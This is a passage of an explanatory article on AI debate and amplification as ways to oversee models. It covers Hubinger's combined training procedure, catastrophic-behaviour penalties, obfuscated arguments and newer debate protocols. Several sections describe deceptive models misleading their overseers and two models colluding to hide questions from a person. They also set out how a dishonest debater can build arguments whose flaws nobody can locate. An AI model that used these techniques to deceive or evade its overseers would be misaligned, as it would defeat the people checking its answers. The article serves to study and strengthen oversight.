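| Draw the conclusion | The Checker copies the conclusions that people draw | A person judges, or a model that predicts a person's verdicts |

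The biggest difference is in the middle row. The Questioner copies people, so on the tram plan it will usually ask about steel prices first, as H does. Bob doesn't have to argue as a person would. If Alice's answer overlooks the unsurveyed ground, Bob gains by pointing that out, even if hardly anyone would have thought of it.

Debate also differs from amplification in its feedback, since a debate produces one verdict on the whole exchange, whereas amplification gives each module a correct output to copy at every step. Irving and colleagues think a developer could adjust the feedback in either direction, and describe the equivalence between the two methods as far from exact.

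### Long games and deep recursion

The two methods also correspond to two definitions of PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with limited memory. A problem is in PSPACE if two perfect opponents can settle it by playing a game with a limited number of moves, after which a simple procedure determines the winner. Equivalently, it is in PSPACE if a recursive procedure can solve it by splitting it into smaller versions of itself, down to a limited depth. In each case, "limited" means growing no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Debate is such a game and amplification is such a recursion, so Irving and colleagues expect them to have similar abilities, at least in theory.

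Their example of counting prime numbers works for both amplification and debate. Suppose the question is how many primes there are below 1,000, which is 168. In amplification, H asks one copy of M about the numbers below 500 and another about the rest, and adds their replies, 95 and 73. Each copy splits its range in the same way, and after about ten splits each range holds a single number, which is easy to check. The whole tree contains about 2,000 questions, but somebody working through it one branch at a time never has to remember more than about ten partial counts, so deep recursion needs little memory.

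Suppose Alice claims in a debate that there are 170 primes below 1,000. She must also say how many are in each half of that range, and since the true counts add up to 168, at least one of her figures must be wrong. If she says 95 and 75, Bob points to the 75. Alice then has to split the range from 500 to 1,000, and Bob again points to a false figure. After about ten rounds, she is making a false claim about a single number. The judge only has to check some additions and whether that number is prime. If Alice had said 168, Bob would have had no winning reply.

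Both methods are shortcuts for working through a tree of questions that is too big to cover in full. Neither helps if H makes the same mistake throughout the tree, because then even covering the full tree would give the wrong answer.

### Why debate can be shallower

Debate can settle some questions in far fewer steps than amplification. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Beth Barnes, who researched debate at OpenAI, compared the two methods on one such question, the choice of a holiday destination.

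Suppose there are 1,000 destinations and H can reliably say which of any two is better. An amplification tree can find the best one through a knockout tournament, which takes 999 comparisons in ten rounds. In debate, Alice names a destination, Bob names another, and H compares them. If Alice names anything but the best destination, Bob can win by naming a better one, so she should name the best one. The tree needs more levels as the list gets longer, but the debate still needs only two statements.

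Debate saves these steps because Bob does the searching. A Questioner who copies people can't ask about the best alternative, because people don't know which one it is. Irving and colleagues therefore expect debate to have an advantage when there are too many potentially relevant subquestions for a person to choose well. The advantage also depends on Bob searching well. If Bob doesn't know about the best destination either, Alice can win with the second-best.

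This also means that H has to find a good way to split up the question in amplification, but only has to recognise whether a proposed argument is sound in debate.

### Two ways to bring them closer

Irving and colleagues suggest making amplification more like debate by training the Questioner adversarially. It would earn reward for helping the Checker find inconsistencies in the Answerer's answers, instead of copying people's subquestions. If the Answerer said that steel prices were the main risk, the Questioner might learn to ask which parts of the route nobody had surveyed. Amplification would no longer depend on people to think of the right subquestions, and debate would lose its advantage on long lists. But the Questioner could also earn reward by making a sound answer look inconsistent, so the Checker would have to be as hard to mislead as a debate judge.

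*A Concrete Proposal for Adversarial IDA* (Hubinger, 2019) describes a related scheme, where IDA stands for iterated distillation and amplification. M splits a question into two subquestions, and a separate adversary model predicts how well M would answer each. M answers the one it is expected to handle better, and the procedure works out the other by splitting it again or asking a person. The procedure adds a little random noise to the adversary's scores, so it sometimes checks the subquestion M was expected to handle better. The adversary learns by comparing its predictions with the errors found. Unlike Bob, it doesn't argue and only helps choose which subquestion to check.

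This directs human effort to where M is weakest. An error deep in a large tree might otherwise go unnoticed, because training may never visit that part. The adversary also makes mistakes easier to find afterwards. If every question splits in two, a tree with ten levels contains 1,023 questions, but a perfect adversary would lead a reader to the faulty one along a single path of ten. One reader suggested letting the adversary send neither, one or both subquestions for further work, depending on its confidence in M's answers, and Hubinger agreed that this would work.

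Hubinger also listed ways the scheme could fail. Either M or the adversary might become much stronger than the other, or both might develop goals of their own and cooperate so that a person never sees some particular question. He had no solution to the second problem.

Irving and colleagues' other suggestion is to move debate towards amplification by training the debaters on human-written statements. For example, a person might take Bob's side in some debates, and M would learn both by copying that person's arguments and from its own wins and losses.

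Later debate designs have also changed who chooses which point to examine. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), for instance, the debater defending the answer chooses which part to debate further.

### Hubinger's combined procedure

In February 2020 Hubinger proposed training one model by amplification and debate at once. This was meant to help with the block-stacking robot problem, because debate supplies a reward that can teach M something useful even when M can't copy Amp(M).

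The debaters are two copies of Amp(M), so each consists of H working with copies of M. The procedure has five steps:

1. Draw a question Q from the training set.
2. Ask Amp(M) for the next argument it would give on Q, considering everything in the transcript so far. The argument should include the answer that the debater supports. Add it to the transcript.
3. Ask Amp(M) whether this argument is a sufficient answer to Q. If not, return to step 2, with the other debater speaking.
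4. Ask Amp(M) whether the even-numbered or the odd-numbered arguments were more helpful in answering Q. The numbering starts at zero, so the even ones are Alice's.
5. Train M on the verdict, on how far its own answers are from Amp(M)'s, and on a penalty for catastrophic behaviour.

The transcript also records how Amp(M) produced each argument, in enough detail for the debaters to inspect the process with transparency tools, which are methods for examining a model's internals. Irving and colleagues had a similar idea of letting each debater see the other's internal calculations. They thought this would make deliberate lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute.

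H takes part in every answer from Amp(M), and a debate with three arguments needs seven answers: the three arguments, a decision after each on whether to stop, and a verdict. Hubinger therefore lets M stand in for H some of the time, more often when M is confident. If H took part in one answer out of ten, this debate would need H 0.7 times on average. M also learns from a snapshot of itself that the developer updates regularly, so that the training target doesn't change every time M does.

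### The penalty for catastrophic behaviour

M might behave well in training and still do something terrible in a rare situation. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, also by Hubinger, describes the penalty meant to prevent this. Ordinary adversarial training looks for inputs that make the model misbehave and trains it to behave well on them. But some inputs are impossible to produce in advance. Christiano's example is a model that misbehaves only when it sees the factors of a very large number that nobody has managed to factor. Training would never include that input, though the model might encounter it years later.

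Christiano's solution is to let the adversary describe the dangerous situation instead of producing it. For example, Amp(M) can reason about "an input that contains the factors of this number" without knowing the factors. Amp(M) estimates how likely the situation is to arise and how likely M is to behave unacceptably if it does. The penalty is the product of these two estimates for the worst description the adversary can find. If the factors had a 1 in 1,000 chance of turning up and M had a 90 per cent chance of misbehaving when they did, the product would be 0.0009. Honest mistakes and failures to do anything useful don't count as unacceptable.

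A clean training record can't replace this check. Suppose M has given a million acceptable answers in training, and every answer has the same unknown chance of being unacceptable. With a uniform prior over that chance, the probability of at least one unacceptable answer in the next 100,000 is about 9 per cent. It may be much higher if M can tell that training has ended.

However, the penalty depends on a good overseer, and the overseer, Amp(M), includes copies of M. If M is already deceptive, those copies may mislead H about M. Hubinger suggests using an older version of M that the developer trusts, and checking often enough to catch a problem before M can hide it.

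### One question from start to finish

Suppose Q is again "What is the largest risk in carrying out the tram plan?" H, playing Alice with the help of copies of M, asks about steel prices, finds something worrying, stops, and argues first that steel prices will rise. The overseer decides that this isn't sufficient, because it doesn't mention the tunnel. Bob, who is H with other copies of M, then argues that nobody has surveyed the ground under the southern half and that bad ground would cost more than expensive steel. The overseer wants to hear a reply.

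Alice now needs to rebut Bob's point. One copy of M finds the old drilling records, which show solid rock along the whole tunnel. The overseer decides that Alice's reply is sufficient and that her arguments were more helpful, so Alice wins. In the earlier version of this example, approval training made M always warn about the ground, because neither H nor the copies of M had seen the records. Here the debate rewards M for finding them. This helps only if M can find them and the overseer can tell real records from invented ones.

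Training then combines the signals. The simplest way is a weighted sum:

loss = −w₁ × reward + w₂ × distance + w₃ × risk

The reward is +1 for the answers that copies of M gave to H on Alice's side and −1 for those on Bob's. The distance is how far M's own answer to a question is from Amp(M)'s, where 0 means they are the same. The risk is the overseer's estimate of the probability of catastrophic behaviour. Suppose the weights are 0.5, 1 and 10, the distance is 0.4 on Alice's side and 0.6 on Bob's, and the risk is 0.01 on both.

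| Side | Reward term | Distance term | Risk term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | −0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Bob | +0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.2 |

Training makes the answers that helped Alice more likely and those that helped Bob less likely. It also moves M's answers on both sides towards Amp(M)'s and away from anything the overseer considers dangerous. The reward term needs an algorithm such as REINFORCE, whereas the imitation term can adjust M directly, given a suitable measure of the distance between M's answers and Amp(M)'s.

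Hubinger also mentions two other ways to combine the signals. The developer could maximise the debate reward while requiring M to stay reasonably good at imitation, or could add a term to the reward for how closely M's answers match the ones it is meant to imitate.

### Sliding between the two methods

The weights let the developer move gradually from one method to the other. Hubinger plans to fade out one signal during training, which researchers call annealing. Fading out the reward leaves imitative amplification, whose limit is HCH, and fading out the imitation leaves debate.

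A simplified version of the tram example shows how the balance shifts. Suppose M's own answer serves as the debater's only argument. As before, b (the ground) beats a (steel prices) and c (the protests), a beats c, and two copies that give the same answer tie. Amp(M) still writes a, b and c with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The distance is the cross-entropy from the section on approval training, and w is the weight of the reward relative to it. Neither copy of M can then do better by changing its probabilities alone when every answer X satisfies

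p(X) = q(X) / (1 − w × r(X))

where q(X) is the probability that Amp(M) writes X, p(X) is the probability that M does, and r(X) is the average reward that X earns against the other copy.

| Weight of the reward, w | a (steel) | b (ground) | c (protests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 69% | 22% | 9% |
| 1 | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| 4 | 17% | 81% | 2% |
| 10 | 7% | 92% | 1% |

With zero weight on the reward, M copies Amp(M) exactly, and as the weight grows, M approaches the winning answer. At weights in between, M neither imitates Amp(M) exactly nor debates optimally, so a developer who stopped at one of these weights couldn't fully rely on the safety arguments for either limit.

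The table treats Amp(M) as fixed, but the hope is that it improves during the debate training. Once M knows about the ground, H has better helpers and may write b more often, and M can then learn b by copying. If Amp(M) did not improve, fading out the reward would return M to writing b a fifth of the time, and the debate training would have no lasting effect. Hubinger says that this approach requires success in the debate game to correlate closely with being a good imitator of HCH. Otherwise the later imitation training undoes what M learned from the reward.

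The point at which the overseer stops the debate also determines whether the procedure is closer to amplification or to debate. If the overseer always accepts Alice's first argument, there is no debate and M learns by imitation alone. The longer the debates go on, the more the procedure resembles ordinary debate. Hubinger likes this because the balance would adjust automatically, with short debates when amplification gives good answers and long ones when it doesn't.

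However, the overseer decides when an answer is good enough, and may be wrong. Amp(M) gave the invented engineer's warning a perfect score, so it would probably have accepted the warning as sufficient, and Bob would never have had the chance to look the engineer up. The reward could make this worse if a debate with only one argument counted as a win for Alice, because M would then earn the most by opening with something that seemed to need no reply. A developer could give one-argument debates no reward, and could require a reply from Bob on a random sample of questions.

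### Does anything enforce honest debate?

The case for debate depends on its equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy. If telling the truth is the best strategy at equilibrium, and training reaches that equilibrium, people can trust the result without following every step of training. A commenter on Hubinger's proposal objected that nothing forces the combined procedure to reach the equilibrium, so it was unclear why the procedure would have debate's benefits.

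Hubinger replied that the game is unchanged, since it is still zero-sum and M still plays against itself. If the developer fades out imitation, training should converge to the equilibrium of debate. Otherwise, the reward is just one part of the loss. So the objection succeeds in the case Hubinger prefers, where the reward fades out. In that case, the safety of the final model depends on HCH, and debate only helps M get closer to it.

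Training by pure debate might not reach the equilibrium either. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest, then forget how to point out lies because they no longer meet any. One debater can then start lying again and win for a while. Training against a pool of past opponents sometimes prevents this. The imitation term might also help by keeping M practising any criticism that Amp(M) still writes, but nobody has tested this.

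The reward also brings back long-term incentives. An answer that M gives early in a debate earns credit from a verdict several arguments later, so M can gain by setting up its next argument. Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA to remove such incentives. Hubinger accepts that even a partial reward of this kind could make it much harder to check that M cares only about its current answer. Playing Bob may add to the problem because, in Hubinger's account of ordinary debate, the second debater has to defend an answer it considers less likely to be right, which makes it hard to train debaters never to deceive.

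### A human in the middle

The same commenter pointed out that the debaters in Hubinger's scheme include a human, who doesn't act as if in a contest. M only advises the human, who then writes the argument. If the human distorts the advice, the best advice may differ from the best move.

The commenter's example is rock-paper-scissors, where the best strategy is to play each move a third of the time. Suppose that whenever M tells H to play paper, H plays rock a third of the time instead. If M recommends each move equally often, H plays rock 44 per cent of the time, paper 22 per cent and scissors 33 per cent, and an opponent who always plays paper will win more often than they lose. M can correct this by recommending paper 50 per cent of the time, scissors 33 per cent and rock 17 per cent. H still plays rock a third of the time when told to play paper, and so plays every move equally often.

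M's advice now differs from the moves H plays. The developer eventually uses M without H, and M on its own would choose paper half the time. An opponent who always played scissors would then win half the games and lose only a sixth. Imitation training makes M choose paper less often, since it trains M to copy what Amp(M) plays. M would then recommend paper a third of the time, and H would play it 22 per cent of the time. If M copies that, H plays paper 15 per cent of the time in the next round. With imitation alone, the bias would gradually remove paper altogether.

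The commenter suggested that this kind of distortion shouldn't occur if H is good enough to trust with amplification, because H with M should then be more capable than M alone. Hubinger agreed that this was roughly his view. He wasn't too worried about the exact equilibrium because he mostly wanted the process to end in amplification. He also expected M and Amp(M) to become nearly the same in the limit, which would restore the equilibrium if the developer chose debate instead.

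This reply works if H passes on good advice unchanged. It fails in the rock-paper-scissors example, because M and Amp(M) agree exactly only when M never recommends paper, which is a bad strategy. The example is artificial, and a real overseer could learn to follow the advice. But H's habit of stopping at steel prices is a similar distortion, and more training of M wouldn't necessarily remove it.

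### Will the two sides oppose each other?

Another reader doubted that the reward would teach M to argue differently on odd and even turns. If there is a correct answer that could convince the judge, M will learn to give that answer whichever side it is arguing. Amp(M) would then be improving one shared answer in several steps, and the transcript would work more like a memory than a debate.

The scoring rule gives Bob some reason to disagree with Alice. If Bob only repeats her answer, the judge will probably consider Alice more helpful because she said it first, and Bob gets −1. Bob does better by improving the answer or exposing a flaw in it. But if the judge credits the clearest statement of the right answer, regardless of who gave it first, Bob can be rewarded for repeating Alice's answer in better words. That would still train M to explain things well, but not to look for errors.

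The reader also noted that the debate continues until the overseer is satisfied, which might never happen with a weak M. Limiting the number of arguments would solve this, but in early debates the overseer would then often have to choose between two poor answers.

Fading out the reward can also defeat Hubinger's purpose in adding it, which was to help when M can't copy Amp(M) closely. If M still can't do so once the reward is gone, the problem returns in full. An M that had learned to estimate the tunnel's overrun as a range would again learn to write a precise and usually wrong figure. Keeping some reward to the end would leave M at one of the intermediate points in the table, without the assurance of a known limit. Fading out the reward is therefore safest when M can copy Amp(M) closely without it.

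### Nobody appears to have tried it

No published training run seems to use the combined loss. According to *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), researchers had not yet evaluated iterated amplification on realistic tasks, even without debate.

The closest experiment is by Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind, in which one model both writes a solution and critiques it. If the author earns r, the critic earns 1 − r. The model was trained to imitate good outputs before it was trained on the debate reward, whereas Hubinger's scheme would train M on both together. The judge also stayed fixed during training and could not consult copies of the debater, though it did read the critique.

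A test of the combined loss could start from a run like that one. The developer could let the judge question copies of the model, add a term for copying the judge's assisted answers, and compare schedules for fading out the reward. Mathematics problems with a hidden answer key would show whether M kept what it learned in debate after the reward was gone. They would show little about HCH, because the answer key measures whether M is right, not whether it answers as a tree of people would.

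## What if an argument is wrong but nobody can find the flaw?

Bob won the debate about prime numbers by pointing to whichever of Alice's two counts was false, so he had to know which one it was. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that a debater can often defend a false answer with an argument whose flaw neither side can find. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem and had no solution to it.

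Barnes and Christiano discovered this problem in debates between people. Barnes said on the AXRP podcast that the debaters were basically pretending to be the models. The debaters knew a good deal of physics and argued about physics problems in front of paid judges who knew little. To qualify, judges had to answer all five questions on a critical-reasoning test correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong. Whenever a dishonest debater found a trick that worked, Barnes and Christiano changed the rules to block it.

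### The earlier rules

One trick was to exploit vague language. Suppose Alice says that the ground survey covers the tunnel "adequately". If Bob later attacks the missing southern half, she can say she meant only that the survey met the legal minimum. If he attacks the legal minimum, she can say she meant something else. Barnes and Christiano countered this with cross-examination, which they had introduced earlier that year in *Writeup*. The system saves a copy of Alice when she makes a statement, and Bob can question the copy later. The copy doesn't know what has been said since, so it can't choose the most convenient meaning. Alice must either settle the details in advance or risk contradicting her copy. People can't be copied, so in the experiments a teammate who had read only the earlier part of the debate could answer instead.

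Other rules dealt with other tricks.

| What a dishonest debater could do | Rule against it |
|---|---|
| Avoid precise answers and steer away from weak points | Both sides state claims and objections in a fixed format, and the debate continues on one disputed claim |
| Make true claims that together suggest something false | Debaters can dispute whether the claims in a round support the answer |
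| Quibble over whether a claim counts as "true" | The judge decides which of two answers is better |
| Return to the same question for ever | Choosing where the debate goes next costs part of the debater's score |

The debates also needed a rule for judging probabilities. Suppose steel prices have a 98 per cent chance of rising. Bob says 98 per cent and Alice says 99.99. If the winner is whoever gave the actual outcome the higher probability, Alice wins 98 per cent of the time by exaggerating. Barnes and Christiano instead scored the accuracy of the probabilities. With a logarithmic score, Alice scores 0.02 more than Bob when prices rise and 5.3 less when they don't, so Bob's average score is about 0.09 higher.

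None of these rules helps when Bob knows that Alice's answer is wrong but can't say where.

### How to hide a flaw from yourself

Suppose Alice has to defend a false claim, F. She picks a statement A that she thinks is as likely to be true as false. She then claims that A is true, and that if A is true then F is true. Exactly one of these claims is wrong. If A is true, the mistake is in the step from A to F, and if A is false, the mistake is in A itself. Alice can split both claims again in the same way, with a new statement each time. After seven rounds she has 128 claims, of which exactly one is false, and she has no idea which, so knowing everything she knows wouldn't help Bob find it.

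In ordinary language, the method is less precise. Alice picks a subclaim that an honest debater might make and that would support her answer, but that has about an even chance of being true if her answer is wrong. Either she ends up defending something true, or she collects many false claims that she can treat as established.

Now suppose Alice says the tram line will stay within its budget. She supports this by claiming, for each of the 100 items in the cost table, that the estimate isn't far too low. Both debaters know from similar projects that the total is wrong. One estimate is far too low, but neither knows which. A judge who checks one item at random finds the mistake 1 time in 100, so it takes 69 such debates to have an even chance of finding it.

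Bob can only say that each item has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong. If 100 steps each have a 99 per cent chance of being right and their errors are independent, the conclusion holds with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. But exactly one step is wrong here, so the errors aren't independent and the conclusion is certainly false, although each step is 99 per cent likely to be true. A judge who is 99 per cent sure of each step doesn't know how much to trust the conclusion. To be 90 per cent sure of a conclusion that rests on 100 independent steps, the judge would need to be 99.9 per cent sure of each one.

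The judge can't reject every long argument, because honest arguments can be long too. If Alice's 100 claims were all true, a dishonest Bob could still say that one was probably wrong and that he didn't know which. The judge would hear the same debate as when one of the claims really was wrong. The judge could tell the two cases apart only if a check found the mistake in the dishonest argument, which would almost never happen.

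Barnes and Christiano could build obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they studied, including one about an iceberg and one about a ball on a string. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, Barnes replied that the team hadn't tested this systematically. The experiments therefore show that such arguments are easy to build, but give less evidence about how hard they are to refute.

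An expert often has to make a long argument. A physicist may be 90 per cent sure of an answer because a certain approach has worked on hundreds of problems, but a layperson can't check that experience. The physicist has to argue for the answer in steps a layperson can follow, and may not be able to find an error in that unfamiliar argument.

Amplification has the same problem, even when no copy of the model lies. In a comment under the 2020 post, Barnes described the amplification version as a tree that includes questions the model can't answer. If H asks 100 copies of M whether each cost estimate is far too low, every copy may truthfully reply "almost certainly not", and H will conclude that the budget is sound. M might have given a better answer if H had asked whether projects like this one overrun. H can't always tell a bad tree from a good one without checking the whole tree.

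### Writing out the whole argument

One solution is to make Alice write down every step of her work. Bob then names one step that he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) studies debates of this kind. "Doubly efficient" means that the honest debater needs little more computation than the task itself takes, growing as T log T for a task of T steps, and the judge needs far less. The honest debater wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgements doesn't grow with T.

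Obfuscation fails here because Alice has to write out her argument down to steps that a person could judge. Suppose she falsely claims that an enormous number is prime. Fast tests can show that she is wrong without finding the number's factors. In a recursive debate, she could say that it has no factors below some midpoint and none above it, and Bob wouldn't know which half to challenge. If she has to write out the whole argument, she must list every possible factor and show that it doesn't divide the number, which would take longer than the age of the universe.

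Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend this to judgements on which people disagree. Their example is a review of whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice searches for studies, throws out those with clear flaws and analyses the rest, recording her reasons. When she rejects a study, she must also predict what share of people would agree that it is flawed. If Bob disputes her prediction, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to what she predicted.

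Small errors in these predictions can add up, so the theorem includes a number K that limits how sensitive the final answer is to them. If people's probability of saying yes to any question shifts by at most one percentage point, the probability of a yes at the end shifts by at most K points. The number of human judgements grows with K² but not with the length of the task. Still, with the constants in the protocol, K = 1 requires about 20 million judgements of the disputed step, so a practical version would have to accept a much looser check.

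The requirement to write everything down also rules out many of the questions people wanted debate for. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) points out that a model may reach an answer by a short route, while the version people could judge is too long for the model to write. The debaters can then explore only part of the argument, so obfuscation becomes possible again.

### Betting on the parts

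*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* keeps the recursion but no longer asks Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits up claims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each part is to be true, and Alice earns money, in effect, by showing that his probabilities are wrong. A debate with d rounds of splitting works like this, where ρ is a number that the developer chooses in advance:

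1. Alice answers yes or no, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes. A computer draws yes or no with that probability. If the draw matches Alice's answer, she earns 1/ρ^(d+1).
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
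4. The computer draws one combination and works out whether the current claim would then be true (1) or false (0). Alice earns the gap between this result and Bob's earlier probability if she called the direction correctly, and loses it if she didn't. The gap counts 1/ρ^d in the first round and ρ times more in each later one.
5. Alice chooses a subclaim, and the debate returns to step 2.
6. After the last split, a person judges the chosen subclaim. Alice wins or loses the gap between the verdict and Bob's probability in the same way, now at full value.

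Bob loses whatever Alice earns. Suppose there is one round of splitting, ρ is 4, and Alice claims that none of ten cost estimates is far too low. One of them is, but neither debater knows which. Bob gives her claim a probability of 0, so she earns nothing at the start. He then says that exactly one estimate is far too low and that each is equally likely to be that one, which gives every subclaim a probability of 0.9. Every draw from this distribution contains one false subclaim, so the main claim always comes out false. That matches the probability of 0 Bob gave it, and Alice again earns nothing.

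She now has to choose an estimate for a person to check. If she says that 0.9 is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so she averages zero. She also averages zero if she says it is too high. Because she doesn't know the flaw, she can't profit from Bob's uncertainty, although the same ignorance protected her in an ordinary debate.

Alice needs protection when she is honest and Bob lies. Suppose eight of 12 comparable tunnels went over budget, and Alice correctly claims that more than half did. The table shows what she earns.

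| What Bob does | At the start | After the split | From the human check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the truth throughout | 0.0625 | 0 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| Gives her claim 0, then tells the truth about each tunnel | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Gives her claim 0, then says that two of the eight, chosen at random, stayed within budget | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In the last row, Bob gives each of the eight tunnels a probability of 0.75 instead of 1, and Alice collects the difference on whichever one she picks. Bob loses more by lying than he gains, because he has to misstate the probabilities of individual tunnels by a lot to overturn the majority.

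When every step of an argument has to hold, Bob can reject a correct claim by understating the probability of each step only slightly. Suppose Alice correctly claims that all of 20 cost estimates are sound. Bob can give her claim a probability of 0 and say that one estimate, chosen at random, is wrong. Each estimate then has a 0.95 probability of being sound, so the human check earns Alice only 0.05 and Bob gains by lying.

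The theorem therefore assumes that Alice's argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a ρ × ε probability of being wrong whenever each subclaim has at most an ε probability of being wrong. The argument about the tunnels has a ρ of 4, and an argument in which n steps must all hold has a ρ of n. If Alice can answer every subquestion and her argument is stable, her average reward is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does. For any strategy Alice adopts, some Bob not too much bigger than Alice can also limit her average reward to about 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions she answers correctly, so she does best by answering correctly.

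The second guarantee doesn't need stability, so the method fails by rejecting good arguments rather than accepting bad ones. If Alice can support a true conclusion only with a long chain of steps, she loses, just as she would with an obfuscated argument, which such a chain resembles. This restriction is mild for questions such as whether most studies support a drug, but severe for mathematical proofs, which a computer might check instead.

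The guarantee's bound on Bob's size includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is about a billion for ten. The proof shows that a good Bob exists but not that training will find one, because it constructs Bob by a procedure that needs the true answers, which nobody could run. The main theorem in the first preprint contained an error in the definition of stability. Three researchers who later joined the project found and fixed it, and the July 2026 version includes the correction.

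*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) presented the protocol on the AI Alignment Forum. In a comment on the post, Barnes praised the technical work but didn't think it should much change people's views on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split up questions.

### Refusing fragile arguments

Li and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, found a simpler protocol in October 2026. Alice splits her claim and says which subclaims are true. Bob may then object that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, and Alice loses if its sensitivity is above ρ. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities he can calculate from the argument's structure, and the debate continues there. A person judges the last claim.

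Suppose Alice says that two-thirds of the papers on a question support her. If most of the papers don't, she must have misdescribed at least a sixth of them. Bob picks one at random from the two-thirds she listed, so he has at least a one in four chance of picking one she misdescribed. If she says that 50 out of 99 papers support her, a single mistake could reverse the result, and Bob can object to that.

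With sensitivity ρ and d rounds, Bob catches a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ^d. For ρ = 4 and three rounds this is 1 in 64, so about 300 debates give a 99 per cent chance of catching it at least once. If each claim had 99 subclaims, the full tree would have 970,299 claims at its bottom level. Honesty is the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does. The guarantee holds for every question, whereas that of prover-estimator debate holds only on average over many questions, and only if Bob can adapt to Alice.

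The same paper proves that no protocol can do fundamentally better if its only access to human judgement is through asking people questions. For a single-round argument in which 100 steps must all hold, any checker that is right at least 90 per cent of the time needs at least 80 human checks. The limit applies even when Bob is honest and can see the whole argument. Getting past it would take extra knowledge about where errors are likely to be or how people judge.

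### How many checks does a person have to make?

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives a far smaller number. It counts how many bits of the question and the debate a judge has to read. Alice writes out every step of a calculation, and Bob gives the location of a wrong one. For a million steps, the judge reads 20 bits for the location Bob gives and three more for the result of that step and its two inputs, 23 in all.

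This provably works for every problem debate can settle in principle. Alice and Bob hold their debate, then Alice writes out the calculation the judge would use to decide who won, and Bob points to an error in it. The number of bits the judge has to read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length, and is about 20 for a question a million bits long. It can't be much lower if every bit of the question matters, because 20 one-bit readings can lead the judge to only about a million different bits.

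The result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so Bob can always find the mistake. If he knew which of the 100 cost estimates was wrong, he could name it in seven bits. If he doesn't know, somebody has to search, and the minimum of 80 checks applies. The small count covers only what a judge needs to confirm a flaw that Bob has already found. It is also measured in bits, and a person may need an afternoon to decide whether a single cost estimate is reasonable.

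### Real judges and real models

These theorems treat human judgement as correct, or as varying at random around a probability that the debaters can predict. They don't cover a judge who makes the same mistake every time. If most raters wrongly think that a study is sound, Alice wins in doubly-efficient debate by predicting their mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate could still work if people gave wrong answers to some questions. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), lists good human input and a solution to obfuscated arguments as separate requirements.

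Training may also fail to produce debaters that play as the theorems require. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained a prover and an estimator on questions about long passages of text. Both started as copies of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, and larger commercial models stood in for the human judge. The estimator learned from the judge's verdicts on each subclaim, but its probabilities didn't steadily improve, and its accuracy stayed around 60 per cent. The prover's average reward remained mostly negative. Models with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better. In a sample debate, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator kept giving probabilities near 0.5.

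Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between what the rules reward and what models can learn through training, but say their results don't refute the protocol. The prover barely changed from its starting model, so the experiment can't show which strategies the rules would encourage in a prover that did learn. The models were also small, the debates were shallow and none of the tests included a deliberately hidden flaw. They suggest first training the estimator alone until its probabilities are accurate, then training both sides together, and then testing them on deep arguments with planted errors.

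## Does training on broken-down tasks work in practice?

Amplification works only if someone can split a hard task into easier ones and the model can learn the hard task from the answers to the easier ones. In their 2018 experiments, Christiano and colleagues tested only the learning, using a program to split the tasks. They trained the model only by imitation, although they expected many important applications to use a reward.

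### Puzzles with a program in place of H

The five tasks were puzzles that a computer can solve exactly, such as finding the shortest route between two points in a network. One used a shuffled list of 64 numbers, each pointing to another. M had to find the number reached by following up to 63 pointers from a given start. For 40 steps, the program used one copy of M to find where the first 20 led, and then another to find where the next 20 led from there. Repeated splitting eventually left single steps, which the program could look up itself.

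Human time would be scarce in a real version, so the team trained a second model to predict the program's subquestions and conclusions. This predictor worked with copies of M to produce the training answers. The team consulted the program between 6,000 and 24,000 times per task, whereas direct training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples. M learned almost as fast from the predictor's answers as from the correct ones, but each question took about twice as much computation because the predictor and the copies had to work out an answer before M could learn it.

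M was always slightly less accurate than Amp(M), and Amp(M) needed several correct answers from M to get a harder question right. Because of this, training moved to larger puzzles only once M could predict at least 85 per cent of the answers it was learning.

The saving in examples was so large partly because the rules for splitting tasks were short and fixed. Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to need many more examples, and said that the experiments did not show whether people could split up real problems.

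### Summarising novels

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained the language model GPT-3 to summarise books, using both copying and reward, with people doing the judging. The books averaged more than 100,000 words, but GPT-3 could read only 2,048 tokens at a time, so a program cut each book into about 200 passages. The model summarised each passage, then summarised those summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and continued upwards until one summary covered the whole book. It also read its own earlier summaries from the same level, so that it had the story so far as context.

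The summariser first learned to reproduce summaries written by paid labellers. The labellers then compared pairs of summaries it generated, and a reward model learned to predict their choices. The summariser was trained on that reward, with a KL penalty to keep it close to the version trained only on the labellers' summaries.

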